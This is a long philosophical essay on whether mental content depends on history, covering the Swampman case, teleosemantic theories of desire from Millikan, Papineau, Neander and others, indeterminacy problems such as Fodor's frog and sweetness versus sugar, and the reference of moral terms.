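The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find it highly counterintuitive to deny that Swampman has any beliefs or desires, though it cites no survey. One reason is that the usual explanations of behaviour fit him so well. He wades towards the bank, steps round a log and stops once he is out of the water. If the log drifted into his new path, he would change direction again. If Davidson did the same, we would say he wanted to get dry.

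Consciousness gives another reason to think that Swampman has states with content. Many philosophers think that what a person feels at a given moment depends only on his physical state at that moment, in which case Swampman feels whatever Davidson would have felt. If he has a sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that something is red, and that is a state with content. Historical theorists can reply, as Dretske does, that feelings, like content, depend on more than the body's present state. Or they can reply, as Neander and Papineau do, that a creature could have feelings without any states that are about anything. The second reply is harder to accept for discomfort than for colour, because it's difficult to imagine finding a feeling unpleasant without in any way wanting it to stop.

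### Biological kinds

Millikan and Neander answered in 1996 that the common judgement about Swampman is false. Like Papineau, they compared the nature of content with that of water. In 1700 it was natural, but wrong, to think that there could be water without H₂O. On their view, the hidden nature of content is a certain kind of history, and biology already has other historical kinds. Offspring must have parents, and on a common view an animal belongs to a species only if it has the right ancestors. Something formed by chance in the swamp could match a cow atom for atom and still not be a cow. By the same standard, Swampman is not a human being, and the states in his head are not desires.

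Neander also attributed this mistake to habit. In nature, anything so intricately organised for a task is the product of a design process, in a broad sense that includes natural selection, so people get used to inferring a function from the appearance of design. They then make the same inference in an imaginary case where it fails.

Classifying animals by descent is useful for prediction. A vet who has examined a hundred cows can predict what is inside the next one, because generations of copying have kept cows alike. If something with no ancestors merely looked like a cow, she could infer little about its stomach from its appearance. But we know from the story that Swampman is an exact duplicate, so everything a doctor knows about human bodies applies to his, and the doctor would set his broken leg in the usual way.

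His belonging to no species also doesn't show that he wants nothing. Octopuses and people belong to different species, and both can want food. The reply needs the premise that desire is a historical kind, like being someone's offspring. Many kinds aren't historical. For example, a drop of water that formed by chance in the swamp would still be water.

### What content is in the actual world

In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), Papineau stopped trying to correct people's judgements about Swampman. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, had pointed out that if Swamppeople have no minds, it would seem all right to kill and eat them. Papineau first thought their consciousness would be reason enough not to. Sundt-Ohlsen replied that most people accept the painless killing of cows, which are conscious too. Killing is clearly wrong when the victim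 can make plans and form relationships, and a creature without contentful states can do neither.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson raised a similar problem in 1997. In Papineau's simplified version of their example, surgeons use silicon implants to treat patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. One night a perfect copy of an implant forms by chance in the laboratory, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. If the copy works, it would be absurd for the patient to complain that it has no history of selection. People seem to care what their mental states do now.

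Papineau accepts this but argues that it doesn't threaten teleosemantics. A traveller dying of thirst in an alien desert would be very glad to find a pool of XYZ, which looks and tastes like water, but that is no evidence against the theory that water is H₂O. The theory identifies what plays the role of water in the actual world. Papineau argues that teleosemantics similarly identifies what plays the roles of belief and desire in the actual world, namely states with histories of selection. Other states could play those roles in an imaginary world, and people there would be right to care about them. Whether we should call Swampman's states "desires" depends on how the English word works, which Papineau considers a side issue.

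This version of teleosemantics is compatible with Swampman wanting everything Davidson wanted, so it no longer implies the dependence claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2002), in *A Pyrrhic Victory for Teleonomy*, try to show that this version collapses into analytical functionalism, the view that beliefs and desires are defined by their causal roles. If Swampman would want to be dry because one of his states plays the right role, then playing that role is enough for wanting. Selection would explain only how humans came to have states that play it, which constitutive theorists never denied.

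Papineau gives a reason for still classifying mental states by their history. Suppose someone spins cotton with a machine that began as a bicycle. Knowing its origin would help us understand the quirks that make it a poor spinning wheel. But he concedes that if we knew all its present causal powers, we might learn nothing more about them from its history. The same may be true of desires. This makes history a useful guide to what a mind will do, which is a weaker claim than that history determines what a desire is for.

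Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that real creatures have been in Swampman's position, because states with content must have appeared at some point in evolution. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a new inner state that responds to water and makes it drink when it needs to, and its young inherit the state. On the usual version of teleosemantics, the young represent water because the state now has a short history of selection, but their mother doesn't, even though she behaves the same way. Papineau couldn't dismiss such an animal as imaginary. One could reply that content emerged gradually. Peters answers that even a gradual process must include a first state with content, but that isn't obvious, since a man can go bald without the loss of any one hair making him bald. Besides, few people have firm opinions about whether so simple an animal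 wants anything.

Papineau has since returned to the stronger view that history is part of what content is. He grants that theories without history explain equally well how representations guide behaviour and when that behaviour succeeds, but he now argues that history unites representational systems as a natural kind. He is responding to Peter Schulte, who objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails. Nobody thinks water's essence is to be the liquid that covers 71% of the earth. Being H₂O has a better claim because it explains why water behaves as it does. Swampman's states have the same present powers as Davidson's without any past selection, so Schulte thinks something the two have in common must explain the powers of Davidson's states.

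Papineau replies that Schulte takes too narrow a view of what can be the essence of a kind. Papineau may well be right about some kinds, since descent explains why cows resemble one another although it is not part of any cow. But history may likewise explain why human desires resemble one another without being necessary for desire. Swampman's state could be about the dry bank and still not belong to the same natural kind as Davidson's.

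The Swampman story may be more than a possible counterexample. Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, reads it as an illustration, and compares the logic of illustrations with that of experiments in cognitive science. We can use the story like a controlled comparison, keeping an agent's present organisation fixed while taking away his past, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that nobody will ever meet Swampman.

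Some historical theorists would let Swampman's states acquire content quickly. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, requires a structure's function to come from a causal reason for its continued presence, but allows Swampman's states to acquire content. Nicholas Shea counts past contributions to an individual's own survival as a source of functions. If feeling cold sends Swampman to the bank and so keeps him alive, the state responsible starts to have the kind of past that gives it a function. He might then want to be dry on his second trip to the bank but not on his first. That would be odd, since he could make both trips in exactly the same way and notice no difference.

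### Functions without a past

Some philosophers, including Tim Schroeder, tie content to function without appealing to history. Schroeder's theory of desire assumes an account of how brain states represent things, and his theory of function supplies one.

Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, explains that for Schroeder a thing has the function of doing whatever a system regulates it towards doing. A regulatory system must carry the information that it has reached its goal state. It must also receive feedback about its condition and output, and this feedback must make it act to reduce the difference between its present state and the goal. The human body regulates its temperature in this way. On this view, a brain state represents something if it has the function of corresponding to it, so there must be a system that would change the state whenever the correspondence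 failed.

When the log in front of Swampman drifts to the left, his visual state changes to match. His visual system does this from the start, so he can represent the log at once. If he can also represent being dry, he can want to be dry, as long as such representations would contribute to reward signals in his brain.

According to Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. A diseased heart has the function of pumping because pumping would help the animal, regardless of what earlier hearts did. Nanay thinks historical theories give no non-circular way to identify which past items belong to the same type as a present one, so he bases functions on the individual trait.

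Nanay applies the theory only to *pragmatic representations*, the mental states that immediately lead to an action. To pick up a cup, for example, a person must represent its position, size and weight. A state represents the cup's weight if carrying information about the weight would contribute to fitness. Swampman could have such states as soon as he reached for a branch. The theory does not yet explain what a person wants, because two people can reach for the same cup in the same way, one to drink from it and the other to wash it. Hundertmark notes that some history may remain in Nanay's theory, since inclusive fitness takes account of relatives, and who is related to whom depends on descent.

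### Hundertmark's dilemma

Both theories depend on what parts of the brain are disposed to do, and Hundertmark argues that this brings them into difficulty. Something can have a disposition that circumstances prevent it from showing. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is soluble, although it won't dissolve if someone drops it in water. Hundertmark's definition allows for this:

*An object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if an object with the same relevant properties would do M in C under standard conditions.*

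An object wrapped in cling film can still be soluble, because the standard conditions for solubility don't include cling film. But in other cases an object's surroundings help determine which dispositions it has. A knight in armour is not vulnerable, mainly because of the armour. Schroeder and Nanay therefore have to decide how to treat the rest of a creature's body and its environment. A blindfold might hide a disposition, as cling film does, or change which dispositions the creature has, as armour does.

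If Schroeder's theory gives states content only while the system would correct them for failing to match the world, creatures lose content too easily. A blindfolded man's visual system would not make such corrections, so its states would represent nothing. Yet people can have vivid visual images in complete darkness. If those images had no content, a woman lying awake at night could not want the chocolate she was picturing.

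Nanay's theory has a similar problem with an animal in a sheltered reserve where keepers control all the breeding. The animal's behavior may make no difference to its fitness, so on this reading it would have no pragmatic representations. Since Nanay uses such representations to distinguish actions from mere bodily movements, the animal would never act, even when it picks up a piece of fruit. Hundertmark also mentions people with total locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can't move even their eyes. Nanay could accept that they perform no actions, but a theory of desire along the same lines would have a more serious problem, because someone who can't move may badly want water.

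If the blindfold is like the cling film, these people and animals keep their content, but Schroeder and Nanay have to say which conditions are standard. Standard conditions vary between dispositions. Aluminium counts as superconducting because of how it behaves at around −272 °C, but water doesn't count as fragile just because it would break if struck at that temperature. For perception, Hundertmark argues, standard conditions include a healthy body and a suitable environment. Following Neander, he takes a normal system to be one disposed to function "as designed", and he thinks design in biology depends on history, most plausibly on selection. Swampman has no history of selection, so he would lose his content again.

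The least promising reply is to accept that content comes and goes with the light. Another is to define standard conditions without appealing to history. Hundertmark says that anyone who takes this route must give an account of those conditions, but someone might be able to provide one. An engineer can often work out what conditions an unfamiliar machine needs from how its parts fit together, and Swampman's eyes obviously suit light better than darkness.

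It is harder to choose between conditions in which his visual system would work equally well. Suppose he puts on glasses that swap left and right. The visual state that used to go with a log on his left now goes with a log on his right, and his visual system tracks the log as reliably as before. Regulation alone doesn't explain why the state should mean *left*. But with the glasses on, he would reach for the log on the wrong side, which is a reason to treat the conditions without them as standard. This reason concerns how his perception and action fit together now, not his past. But it moves Schroeder's theory towards interpretationism, because it depends on more of the agent than the system that regulates his visual states. One might instead say that a blindfolded man's thoughts keep the content they had while he could see, but then their content would depend on his history, even if only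 on the last few minutes.

Hundertmark thinks the best way around the problem is to base functions on what traits of a certain type do, not on an individual's dispositions. Gualtiero Piccinini's theory does this by defining a trait's function as a regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. A blindfolded man's eyes would keep their function because other people's eyes work. But the theory then has to settle whether Swampman's eyes are of the same type as ours. They are if the type depends on structure rather than descent, but it is strange that the eyes of people he has never met would help determine what his visual states represent.

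### Water and elms

If Swampman has any desires, he plausibly desires water. He goes to a pool when he is thirsty and stops seeking water after he drinks. The liquid around him is H₂O, so there is no XYZ for his desire to be about. A replica that formed on Putnam's Twin Earth might want XYZ instead, but its present surroundings would be enough to explain the difference.

The replica's desire may be less definite when he can't recognise its object. Suppose the man in the swamp was on his way to order an elm although, like Putnam, he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His replica goes to the nursery and asks for "an elm". The man's word applied to elms because he had learned it from people who used it for elms, but the replica learned it from nobody. The replica is ready to let the nurseryman decide which trees are elms, and that may be enough for him to want an elm. But suppose the replica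 had wandered into a town where people call beeches "elms". The original man would have got the wrong tree there, at least on his first visit. The replica had never used the word before, so it is hard to see what would make a beech the wrong tree for him. If that is right, the two men could make the same request in the same town and want different trees.

### Love for a particular person

Love for a particular person gives the dependence claim its best support. Suppose the man in the swamp was a father, and his replica sets off for home, apparently remembering years of bedtime stories and worrying about the daughter's cough. The replica has never met her, so he may not love her yet, even though everything in his mind fits her.

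A more ordinary example suggests this is wrong. A man wakes up with the delusion that he has a nine-year-old daughter called Clara, who has a gap in her teeth and is learning the cello. He worries about her constantly. By chance, there is a girl in Lisbon who matches his idea of Clara in every detail. It would be strange to say that he loves the girl in Lisbon, because nothing connects him with her. As Papineau notes in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Gareth Evans held that one can have beliefs about a particular thing only if it exists. But the girl in Lisbon does exist, so some further relation is necessary.

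The relation doesn't require a meeting. A soldier can love a daughter born after he went abroad, whom he knows only from photographs and his wife's letters. These connect him with her because she is the child his wife photographed and wrote about. If they had been about another child, they would have connected him with that child, however alike the two children were.

To test the dependence claim, suppose that Adam and Ben have each brought up a girl, and each calls his girl Mouse. The girls are exact doubles, and the men are alike in everything they think, feel and are disposed to do. The men are sitting side by side in a hospital while both girls sleep in the next room. Ben's girl is seriously ill and Adam's is well. Each man wants Mouse to be well, so Adam has what he wants and Ben doesn't. But nothing about the men's present organisation or surroundings explains why their desires are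 about different girls. Their desires differ because each man brought up a different girl. A birth certificate may connect Ben with his daughter, but if a clerk swapped the girls' certificates, each man would still love the girl he brought up.

Someone who allows only present facts would have to say that neither man loves one of these girls rather than the other. That is much harder to accept than the claim that Swampman wants to be dry. So the dependence claim seems true of love for particular people, even if it is false of many general desires.

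This isn't evidence for teleosemantics in particular. Millikan can explain why Ben would be making a mistake if he took the other girl home. On her account, natural selection favoured mechanisms for recognising faces in general, and when such a mechanism learns a particular face, it acquires the purpose of recognising that one. But we can explain Ben's mistake just as well without mentioning selection, by saying that the girl he loves is the one he came to know. Constitutive theorists can say this too, as long as they allow that much history to matter.

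Contact does not make an attitude love, however. Another man might have brought up his daughter with the same meals and bedtime stories and feel only resentment for her. Their past together helps to explain why she is the one he resents. Ben's attitude is love because he is afraid for his daughter, delighted when she is happy, and ready to sit up all night in the hospital. If an implant formed by chance gave the resentful man these feelings and dispositions, it would be natural to say that he had come to love his daughter, though one might doubt, as in Mele's cases, whether the love was fully his own.

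A past causal link can determine which person someone loves, while his present attitudes determine that he loves her. A father's replica, formed by chance and on his way to the father's home, has the feelings that go with love, but they are not yet about anyone. When he sees the daughter open the door, his feelings can begin to be about her. If a double of the daughter had opened it, they could have come to be about the double instead. The father would have been mistaken to greet the double as his daughter, but the replica would not have confused her with someone he already loved. It is unclear how long he would have to know the girl before he loved her, but parents sometimes come to love a newborn within hours.

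## Whether a history picks out one object: sweetness, sugar, calories or genes

Ben's past can settle which girl he loves because he brought up only one of them. The past behind the human liking for sweet food is harder to use this way because it contains several things the liking might be for. An ancestor who liked sweet things looked for them and tasted sweetness. She also swallowed sugar, which gave her energy. The energy helped her survive and so leave more copies of her genes, including those behind the liking.

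If the sufficiency claim is true, facts like these should determine which of the results people want when they want something sweet. The results usually came together in the past, but they are different satisfaction conditions because a person can get one without the next.

| Possible object | How someone could get it without the next result |
|---|---|
| A sweet taste | She drinks lemonade that contains only artificial sweetener |
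| Sugar | She eats honey, but an illness stops her from absorbing it |
| Energy | She absorbs the sugar, but she already eats too much for her health |
| Survival | She lives to ninety without having children or helping relatives to have any |

Natural selection favoured the liking because of every result in the series, including the last, copies of her genes, so each result counts as a function on Neander's definition. If sweet things had contained no sugar, or sugar had supplied no energy, looking for them would have wasted time that people could have spent finding roots and meat. Extra energy that saved nobody's life, and extra years that added no descendants, would have made no difference to later generations. History does rule out some other effects, such as the sticky fingers people got from honey and the wasps it attracted, because they did nothing to preserve the liking.

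Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, calls such a series of effects a concertina, and borrows Neander's example of a mountain antelope. A trait alters the antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then live on higher ground, where food is plentiful, so it has more young. Neander and Papineau agree that all these effects are functions of the trait. This is not a problem for biologists, since a trait may have several functions. But it creates an indeterminacy for a theory of desire, because someone who wants a sweet taste may have no interest in the other four results.

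### Fodor's frog

The best-known version of this problem concerns a frog. When a small black object moves past, the frog's brain enters a certain state and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the evolutionary past of frogs, most such objects were flies. Jerry Fodor argued that selection favoured the state equally for its good effects when flies were present and when small black objects were present. A theory based on selection therefore can't determine which of the two the state represents. A frog that snaps at a speck of dust has made a mistake if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small black objects.

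Fodor thought the trouble lay in natural selection itself. He held that selection depends on the situations in which a trait is useful, however one describes them, and that "fly" and "small black thing" picked out nearly the same situations. Papineau disagrees. Biologists ask why a trait was useful as well as when, so they count only the features that made a causal difference. Without this restriction, the frog's state might represent any artificial property that past flies happened to share. But the restriction doesn't remove the indeterminacy, because a fly's size and colour set off the frog's response, and its being a fly helped to make the response useful.

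Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows why selection cannot settle which of two correlated properties a detector indicates. He imagines a creature with a detector for orange round things, most of which are peaches, and proves that the detector contributes the same amount to fitness whether we describe it as indicating peaches or orange round things. The same holds for sweetness and sugar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ancestor tastes 100 plants and eats the 40 that are sweet. Of these, 36 contain sugar and add 5 units of fitness each, while the other 4 are mildly poisonous and reduce her fitness by 1 unit each. The plants she leaves do not affect her fitness.

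*As a guide to sweet things: 40 successes × 4.4 units on average = 176*

*As a guide to sugar: (36 successes × 5 units) − (4 mistakes × 1 unit) = 176*

Selection depends on the total, which is the same under both descriptions because they cover the same meals. The descriptions differ only over whether eating the poisonous plants was a success with a bad result or a mistake.

Millikan says the frog's state represents food, because snapping did no good unless food was there. Papineau asks why she stops at food. A fly that made the frog ill or sterile would have done no good either, so by the same reasoning the state could represent something that preserves health or helps the frog reproduce.

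Neander looks instead for the effect whose absence would show that the trait itself had failed. If an antelope takes up no extra oxygen, its lungs may be at fault, but if the trait has not altered its haemoglobin, the trait itself has failed. She concludes by similar reasoning that the frog's state represents small dark moving things. Papineau likes the test but disagrees with how she applies it to the frog. He argues that the first effect of the frog's state is that its tongue comes out. In his view, "detecting small dark things" is not a further effect, and is too close to "representing" them to help explain what representing is.

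Papineau suspects philosophers disagree about the frog because there is no fact to discover. Bergman also argues that we should accept indeterminacy as a real feature of some representations, comparable to vagueness, and thinks it need not spread harmfully to beliefs and desires. This seems reasonable for frogs as philosophers usually describe them, though Papineau has heard that real frogs stop snapping once they have eaten enough. Accepting indeterminacy is less attractive for people, who may have firm views about whether artificial sweetener will do.

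Paul Pietroski invented an animal that seems to have a definite desire even though its history suggests a different one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case, the kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that they enjoy and that occurs when they see red. Every morning they climb a hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Selection favours the mutation only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see red. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, their brain state represents the absence of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

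Millikan replies that animals must be able to represent properties that don't affect their senses. A tortoise can represent food, although it can't see that a leaf is nutritious. She is probably right about the tortoise, but it may differ from the kimu in how it responds to disappointment. If a tortoise stopped seeking leaves that looked right but never nourished it, that would be a reason to think it had treated their look as a sign of food. A kimu that keeps seeking red whether or not it leads to safety isn't treating red as a sign of safety.

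### Short-term goals

Papineau rejects the suggestion that people really want copies of their genes. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, he accepts that natural selection builds organisms for one ultimate end, passing on genes. But he argues that people choose actions likely to satisfy their existing desires, such as those for warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream, rather than whichever action is most likely to pass on their genes. Satisfying these desires tended to help people reproduce, and aiming directly at reproduction would probably have been too hard for their brains.

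Papineau calls this arrangement one design option among several. He imagines "super-rational" beings whose only aim is to pass on their genes and who do whatever the available information suggests will achieve it. Insects are at the other extreme, with fixed routines that new information hardly affects. He argues that people aren't super-rational, since they keep eating chocolate after they learn that it only makes them fat and does nothing for their reproductive success.

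This is convincing, but the evidence concerns how people make decisions now. Suppose that super-rational beings evolved alongside our ancestors, ate the same honey and left as many descendants. Eating honey had the same series of effects in both populations, and those effects explain why the habit lasted. Yet a super-rational being wants honey only as a means to having descendants and would lose interest if it learned that honey didn't help with that, whereas a human would keep eating it. Since the selected effects are the same but the desires differ, those effects don't fix what either of them wants.

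Papineau could correctly reply that the two histories differ, because selection preserved one kind of decision system in our ancestors and another in theirs. But this reply makes the organisation of a mind part of the explanation, whether one describes it in the ancestors or in their descendants. Papineau has no reason to object, since he never held that causal origin is enough by itself.

He later proposed a way to choose among a desire's selected effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identified the content of a desire with its *specific function*, the immediate effect the desire produces at the lowest level of functional analysis where it appears as a single component. Gaining energy and copying genes happen too late to qualify. Bodily movements come before eating, but they vary with a person's beliefs. One person who wants something sweet might open a cupboard,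 while another might take honey from a beehive. A defender can therefore say that eating something sweet is the first effect such desires regularly have in common.

That still leaves two candidates, the sweet taste and the sugar, because the woman gets both in the same mouthful. Neander's test doesn't separate them either, since when honey is out of reach she gets neither, and nothing is wrong with her desire. According to the encyclopedia, it is controversial whether Papineau's proposal fully removes the indeterminacy.

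What would separate them is how a person responds when the two come apart. Suppose Priya and Mina grew up in a village where everything sweet contained sugar. Both came to love lemonade, and in both of them the same effects strengthened the liking. One day the shop starts to sell lemonade made with artificial sweetener. Priya likes it just as much, and learning what is in it doesn't bother her. Mina loses interest as soon as she reads the label, and would rather swallow sugar in a tasteless capsule. The natural conclusion is that Priya wants the taste and Mina wants the sugar. (If Mina would accept starch just as readily, energy becomes a better candidate.)

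Something in the past must have made the two women different, perhaps a remark that Mina once overheard. But the same effects could have preserved the liking for lemonade in both women, and a selectionist theory relies on facts about which effects did that.

### Adaptations and goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, also denies that organisms pursue copies of their genes, following the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Taste buds directed people towards sugar and fat when these were scarce, and they still do now that many people eat too much of both. Someone deliberately trying to spread her genes would never eat a cookie unless she was starving. Yudkowsky concludes that organisms execute adaptations, meaning that they use traits that spread their ancestors' genes, even in conditions where those traits no longer have that effect.

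He compares a taste bud to a screwdriver. The intention that the screwdriver turn screws is in the designer's mind, not in the steel, and a Phillips screwdriver won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw. Similarly, a taste bud exists because generations of ancestors ate sweet things and had children, but the taste bud itself is a sensor connected to reinforcement circuits, which make a person want more food like what she just ate.

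A chess program plays for a win by following instructions, because it compares moves by how much they improve its position. Organisms don't maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations in the same sense. A woman in a cake shop, for example, doesn't compare cakes by how many descendants they are likely to bring her.

Yudkowsky's account therefore makes it hard to believe that she wants copies of her genes, but it does not identify what she wants. "Food like the food she has just eaten" could be food that tastes the same, contains as much sugar or supplies as much energy. The comparison with tools doesn't help, because a screwdriver's purpose can depend on who picks it up, but a woman's desire for chocolate does not become a desire for the confectioner's profits, however well he exploits it.

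### Too many conditions of success

Some critics of teleosemantics turn this difficulty into a general objection. The conditions under which a mental state helped an organism usually outnumber the things the state could plausibly be about. Defenders must therefore choose among the conditions, and the critics regard the choice as ad hoc. If the critics are right, teleosemantics loses the scientific standing that its defenders hoped to get from evolutionary theory.

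The objection is strongest against someone who picks sweetness only because everyone expects that answer. Papineau gives a better reason by appealing to the structure of human decision-making. His choice isn't ad hoc, but it doesn't follow from the history of selection.

Neander's recent theory of perception includes a principled rule for choosing one object from a selection history, but the rule would work badly for desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she uses it to explain why we see a chair and not the light it reflects. Selection favoured visual systems that respond to the light because they thereby respond to objects, and not the other way round. The same rule would lead away from sweetness as the object of our liking for sweet food, because selection favoured seeking sweetness as a means to sugar, sugar as a means to energy, and so on until we reach genes.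 In perception the series has a natural limit, since a visual system can't respond to what doesn't affect it, but the effects of a desire have no such limit.

Martínez thinks it is a mistake to look for a single winning condition. He combines the conditions instead, using Richard Boyd's view that some natural kinds are clusters of properties which an underlying mechanism keeps together. For the creature that eats peaches, the procedure has three steps:

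1. Take some of the properties that explain why selection favoured the detector, including one that the creature can detect (being orange and round) and one that is useful to it (being nutritious).
2. Find the mechanism that kept those properties together in its surroundings, which was probably the reproduction of peaches.
3. Add every other property that this mechanism keeps with them, such as the peach's DNA.

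The resulting cluster is the kind *peach*, so the detector represents peaches, and a cardboard orange would fool it. Other starting pairs should lead to the same cluster. But Martínez has to prevent the mechanism from being too large. If the whole earth regulated itself, a single mechanism would keep peaches together with the planet's iron core. He therefore chooses the mechanism whose cluster lies wholly within every rival mechanism's cluster.

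For sweet food, the procedure starts with sweetness and energy. Both the reproduction of fruit trees and the chemistry of sugar kept these two properties together. Chemistry gives the smaller cluster of properties, because the fruit cluster has sugar's properties plus seeds and peel. The procedure therefore seems to yield sugar, which is a sensible answer, and Martínez does not reach it by simply picking the condition that suits him.

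But on this account Priya wants sugar too, because she has the same kind of ancestors as Mina. Her new lemonade would then fail to satisfy one of her desires, though she notices nothing missing and doesn't care when she learns the facts. She might have both an inherited desire for sugar and a later, acquired desire for the taste, but the only evidence for the second is how she now responds to lemonade, and nothing in those responses is evidence for the first. However, Martínez designed the procedure for simple innate states that indicate what is around an animal. He says that human beliefs get their content in a more complicated way, and the same is presumably true of most human desires.

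### Winning at chess

Our ancestors had sweet fruit but not chess, so wanting to win at chess poses the same problem as wanting to climb Everest backward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Berent Enç and Barry Loewer raise this problem against Papineau, and also point to desires that can't help bring about their own satisfaction, such as the desire for sunny weather.

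Learning can supply some of the missing history. Suppose Leila's uncle taught her to play and gave her a toffee whenever she won, and these rewards preserved her habit of trying to win. Each win brought a checkmate, her uncle's praise, a toffee and a sweet taste. All of them may have strengthened the habit, so her history again leaves several candidates for what she wants. If she now plays strangers without any toffee, studies her losses and feels cheated when an opponent lets her win, she wants to win. She could also have wanted to win during her first game, before any victory had rewarded her.

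Derived functions, which a new state gets from the mechanism that produces it, could cover the first game. Martínez adopts this idea from Millikan for states that selection has not favoured directly. Papineau relies on the fact that thoughts have parts, which he introduces to solve a problem about beliefs. Actions based on the belief that snow is white serve the belief's purpose if and only if snow is white. But snow is always white and grass is always green, so they also serve it if and only if grass is green. To exclude grass, Papineau first works out what the concepts *snow* and *white* contribute to all the beliefs that contain them, then builds the truth condition from those contributions.

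He could treat desires in the same way. Leila's concept of winning might get its content from races and arguments, and her concept of chess from watching her uncle move the pieces. She can then combine them in a desire that nobody has rewarded. This also allows for desires that can't promote their own satisfaction, since the concepts of sun and tomorrow have other uses. The encyclopedia adds that the solution would need more detail to be fully convincing. A person can form any number of new desires from a limited stock of concepts. This raises the same problem as derived functions, because many rules of combination fit the desires the person has already formed.

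Even with the right rule, Leila is like the climber who wants Everest on Monday and soup on Tuesday. The history of her concepts doesn't settle whether she wants to beat her uncle or, on his birthday, wants him to beat her. That depends on how she combines the same concepts at the time.

### When a function changes

A trait may also have had different functions at different times, as the penguin's flippers did. In the 1990s, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed the "modern history" repair, which counts only recent selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selection can continue even when every member of a species has the trait, so long as it removes new mutations that would damage it. Selection cannot act when there is no variation at all. For such periods, Schwartz suggests that a trait keeps its function if it is still useful.

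The repair works well for flippers but has odd consequences for desires. Suppose sugar becomes so plentiful that liking it no longer helps anyone survive or reproduce, and this remains true for many generations. If the desire for sweet things got its content from that function alone, it would eventually stop being about anything, even though people kept choosing and enjoying cakes as before. Or suppose the liking becomes useful in a new way, because people who eat cake together form alliances. The desire for sweet things might then become a desire for allies, even in someone who prefers to eat cake alone.

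A teleosemanticist can avoid these results by giving more weight to learning. Every cake a person enjoys helps to preserve her own desire for cake, whatever is happening to the population's genes. Counting learning makes the relevant history much more recent and keeps the object of the desire closer to what she seeks. But unless she has experienced sweetness without sugar or sugar without sweetness, her history fits both, as Priya's and Mina's did.

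### Populations and individuals

Some critics think natural selection is the wrong kind of explanation. In 1990 Lickliter and Berry introduced the term *phylogeny fallacy* for explaining how an individual develops by describing how its population evolved. For example, someone who calls the startle reflex in newborns innate may mean that it evolved, but that does not explain which processes produce it in a baby.

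Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, argues that the usual forms of teleosemantics are open to a similar charge. A theory of content should identify the present causes that distinguish a person, whose states are about things, from a stone, whose states are not. It should also explain why one member of a species makes a mistake when another does not. Rama argues that selection in a population can't explain these differences because it is not a process in the individual. In Rama's view, saying that each individual inherits information from its ancestors repeats the fallacy, because it puts the history of a population in the place of a mechanism.

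The charge damages the sufficiency claim. Suppose an infection leaves Mina's sister unable to enjoy anything sweet. The sisters share ancestors who benefited from eating honey, so their ancestry can't explain why only Mina still wants lemonade. The explanation must refer to a current difference between their brains.

Teleosemanticists can reply that they offer a constitutive explanation of what a desire is for, not an explanation of how it develops or moves someone to act. A constitutive explanation can include the past, as the case of the banknote showed. Teleosemanticists can also use a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between two questions, what makes a state represent anything at all and what makes it represent one thing in particular. Millikan answers the first partly by appealing to mechanisms that produce and use representations. A stone has no such mechanisms,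 and an illness can change how they work in one sister and not in the other. Selection among ancestors helps to answer the second question.

This reply shows that Millikan and Papineau are not simply confusing two kinds of explanation, because neither relies on ancestry alone. Rama recommends replacing population histories with *lineage explanations*, which are historical explanations based on the causes at work within individuals. Such a history might describe how the connections between tongue and brain changed from one generation to the next. It would be closer to what happens inside a person who wants something sweet. But it would not by itself settle whether the desire is for sweetness or sugar, because the two occurred together in food in nearly every generation.

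## What moral values are about: causal origin, evolved function and conceptual role

Mina easily finds out whether she wants sugar or sweetness when she reads the label on the lemonade, but it can be harder to find out what moral values are about. Irene is on a jury, and she thinks the law the defendant broke is unjust. She wants to do what is right, but she doesn't know whether that means voting to acquit him. She doesn't just want to do whatever she now believes is right, or she would have no reason to keep thinking about the case. If she votes to acquit and that is wrong, she won't have got what she wanted, though she may never know it. What would satisfy her desire therefore depends on what "right" refers to, so a theory of what moral words refer to is also a theory of what people like Irene value.

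Many good people seldom have a desire of this kind. A man who pulls a child out of a river wants the child to live, and he doesn't need to know that saving her would be good. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, applies Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many" to the idea that he should check whether it would be. Theories about moral words therefore bear only on the values that people hold in moral terms.

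### Causal regulation

On the simplest historical theory, "right" refers to the property that people first called by that name, as long as each later speaker has intended to refer to whatever the previous one did. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes a theory of this kind, which extends Saul Kripke and Putnam's account of names and words like "water" to moral words. What "right" refers to then depends on how its first speakers used it, and nobody knows anything about them. If they used it for whatever their chief ordered, then Irene, who wants to do what is right, wants to do what a chief would order.

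Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, has a causal theory that gives the first speakers no such power. He is defending moral realism, on which some moral statements are true, largely independently of anyone's opinions, and ordinary moral reasoning can discover them. His account of "good" comes to this:

1. A term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. The property then *regulates* the use of the term.
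2. A certain cluster of human goods regulates the moral use of "good".
3. So "good" refers to that cluster.

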